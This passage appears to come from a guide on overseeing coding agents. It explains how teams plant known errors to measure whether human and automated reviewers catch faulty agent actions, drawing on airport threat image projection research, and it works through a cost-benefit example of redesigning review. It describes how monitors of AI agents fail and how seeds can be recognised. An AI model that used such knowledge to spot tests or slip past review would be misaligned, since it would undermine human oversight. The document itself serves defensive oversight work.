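Sampling more heavily also helps a team test an automated reviewer. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a sample of 100 with the same defect rate contains two defects. Missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The book recommends including groups where the team expects its automated monitor to fail, and sampling again after major changes to the agents or tools.

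### Seeded errors

Audit samples reveal errors that never reached a reviewer. To find out how many errors reviewers miss among the items they do see, a team can use seeded errors, which are known-bad items placed in the review queue and prevented from taking effect. Anthropic did this with hired testers in its planted-command experiment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends that organisations do it with their own reviewers.

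Under the framework, teams can test their review process with invented failures, known-bad outputs and replays of near misses. The team already knows the right answer for an invented failure. For a past case, people with enough time and resources should first decide what the right answer was. The team can then compare their judgment with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

Seeds are more realistic if they copy faults that the team's agents have made. They should also vary in difficulty, because a team that plants only blatant errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports an experiment with errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Nearly every AI reviewer caught a larger share of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

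Some seeds should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 of them, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions. People may miss different things than AI reviewers do. In the address task, a comparable seed would be a migration that leaves out the update to the invoicing program.

The software has to make seeds harmless whatever the reviewer decides. For a permission prompt, it can show the seeded command without running it, then show the real prompt. For a code change, it can put the fault in a separate copy, refuse to merge that copy even if the reviewer approves it, and then show the reviewer the original change. The copy should be kept where the coding agents can't read it, so that they don't reuse the faulty code.

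How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on how much checking they have time for. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that might contain one wrong financial figure. It caught about a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A team should test reviewers on both quiet and busy days, at random times and with equally difficult seeded errors. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a lower detection rate comes from the workload or from harder errors.

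### What airports learned from planted images

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. According to Schwaninger and Wales, the idea predates airport screening, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors. The airport version, threat image projection, adds prerecorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%. When screeners press a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image.

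Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Scores needed about 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. They consider this enough for a first impression. If a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

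The scores also predicted how well screeners found real prohibited items carried by undercover testers. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing one of these tests. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

Unrealistic images may explain part of the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. The share was 8% when the threat was inside a bag, but 65% when it was among loose items in a tray. One unrealistic image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

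Few software teams could collect 100 results per reviewer for every kind of review. If 3% of items are seeds, a developer who answers 700 prompts a day sees 21 seeds a day and reaches 100 in five days. A team lead who reads 12 pull requests a day would need about 280 working days. For code review, measuring the whole team's detection rate is therefore more realistic than comparing individuals.

### Objections to testing reviewers

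Reviewers may resent hidden tests, especially if managers use the results to punish them. Screeners at the airport knew that the system was testing them, but not which bags would contain planted images. A software team can likewise tell reviewers that some decisions are planted without saying which ones, and can avoid drawing conclusions about individuals from a handful of these tests.

Telling reviewers about the tests may change how they work. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate. Seeding also makes errors more common, which can itself improve detection. In a video surveillance simulation described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when threats were more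 frequent. This helps while seeding continues, but once it stops, the measured detection rate may be higher than the real one.

Seeds also take review time away from real work. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 80 seeded code changes takes 20 hours. That can be worthwhile if the results change which reviews the team does, but the time is wasted if the team changes nothing. Reviewers may also relax once the software has revealed a seed. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe when the system says it contains no planted image. They recommend continuing undercover tests as well.

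Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. At the airport, detection of planted images rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when average detection approaches 90%. A software team can show a colleague a mixture of seeds and real faults and ask which are seeds. If the colleague does much better than chance, the seeds need to look more like real faults.

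### What routine indicators can and cannot show

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. They also recommend tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time per review, the escalation rate, the override rate and the detection rate for seeded errors. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. A team can set the limit by finding the load at which reviewers begin to catch a smaller share of seeded errors.

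The seeded-error rate is the only one of these indicators that directly measures whether reviewers catch errors. The others are easier to collect and can give an early warning, but each can be misleading. The cases in this table are invented.

| Indicator | What it can show | Misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the agents' work or the reviewers' habits | It falls from 97% to 90% because a new agent submits code that doesn't run. Reviewers look stricter but still miss subtle faults |
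| Time per review | Whether a reviewer had time to read the item at all | Somebody opens a change, goes to lunch and approves it afterwards, and the software records a 50-minute review |
| Override rate | How often people overturn an automated reviewer's decision | People overturn 30% of its blocks before a deadline. This looks like independent judgment, but half of those blocks were right |
| Queue age | Whether requests arrive faster than people answer them | Requests expire after 30 minutes, so the queue never looks old, however many go unanswered |

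Airport data show that a manager can't tell from review times alone whether faster reviewers are missing more threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour without a break. As a session went on, the screeners spent less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search. At low and average workloads, their detection of planted threats did not measurably decline, but at high workloads it did.

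In the same study, differences between screeners explained much more of the variation in detection than workload and time did. A team with a low average detection rate should therefore also consider training and who does which reviews, though it needs enough seeds to compare people fairly.

To test whether reviewers understand what they approved, Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed work and asking the reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. The team can then compare the reviewers' answers with the records.

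### One adjustment cycle

The team with 21,000 changes has two reviewers. Besides reading code, they answer 10,000 prompts a quarter about downloading software packages, spending 30 seconds on each. After a quarter of audits and seeding, the team makes three changes to its review process.

First, it removes the download prompt. The reviewers stopped only nine of 100 seeded downloads. A security engineer examined 3,000 randomly chosen downloads that they had approved and found none harmful, so the harmful share is probably below 0.1%. Each answer costs $1 of the reviewer's time, so the prompt could pay for itself only if a harmful download cost more than $11,000:

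$1 / (0.001 × 0.09) ≈ $11,100

A package that steals passwords could easily cost more than that, so the team replaces the prompt with a fixed rule that blocks packages outside an approved list. Tested on the same 100 seeds, the rule blocks 97.

Second, the team adds a review of settings changes. The audit found faults in 4% of these changes, and the team estimates that each fault costs $1,500. A five-minute review costs $10, so it is worthwhile if reviewers stop more than one fault in six. Nobody knows yet whether they will, so the team plants known faults in the new queue from the first week to measure the share that reviewers stop.

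Third, it raises the threshold for reading application changes from 50 to 100 lines. Reviewers stopped 16 of 40 seeded faults on days when each had more than two and a half hours of review, and 26 of 40 on lighter days. With so few seeds, the real difference could plausibly be between 4 and 46 percentage points.

The new threshold removes 300 reviews of changes with an expected loss of $40 each. At the busy-day detection rate of 40%, those reviews prevented $4,800. The 500 longer changes have an expected loss of $300 each, or $150,000 in total, so the team breaks even if detection on them rises by 3.2 percentage points. The three changes together also reduce the review time:

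| Review | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Download prompts | 83 | 0 |
| Settings changes | 0 | 83 |
| Database scripts | 67 | 67 |
| Application changes | 200 | 125 |
| Total | 350 | 275 |

Each reviewer's average falls from 2.7 to 2.1 hours a day. Detection may improve less than the seeding results suggest, because busy days may also have been days with deadlines. The team can check this by seeding again next quarter.

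The audit of 600 unreviewed changes took 100 hours, so the team plans a smaller one. Settings changes no longer need auditing because people now read them all. The auditors will sample 60 of the application changes between 50 and 100 lines and 150 of the other small edits, which will take 35 of the 75 hours saved. If the application changes carry much more than $40 of risk each, the team will lower the threshold again. If reviewers stop fewer than one in six of the seeded settings faults, the team will replace that review with an automated check or give the reviewers better evidence, such as a trial run with the new settings.
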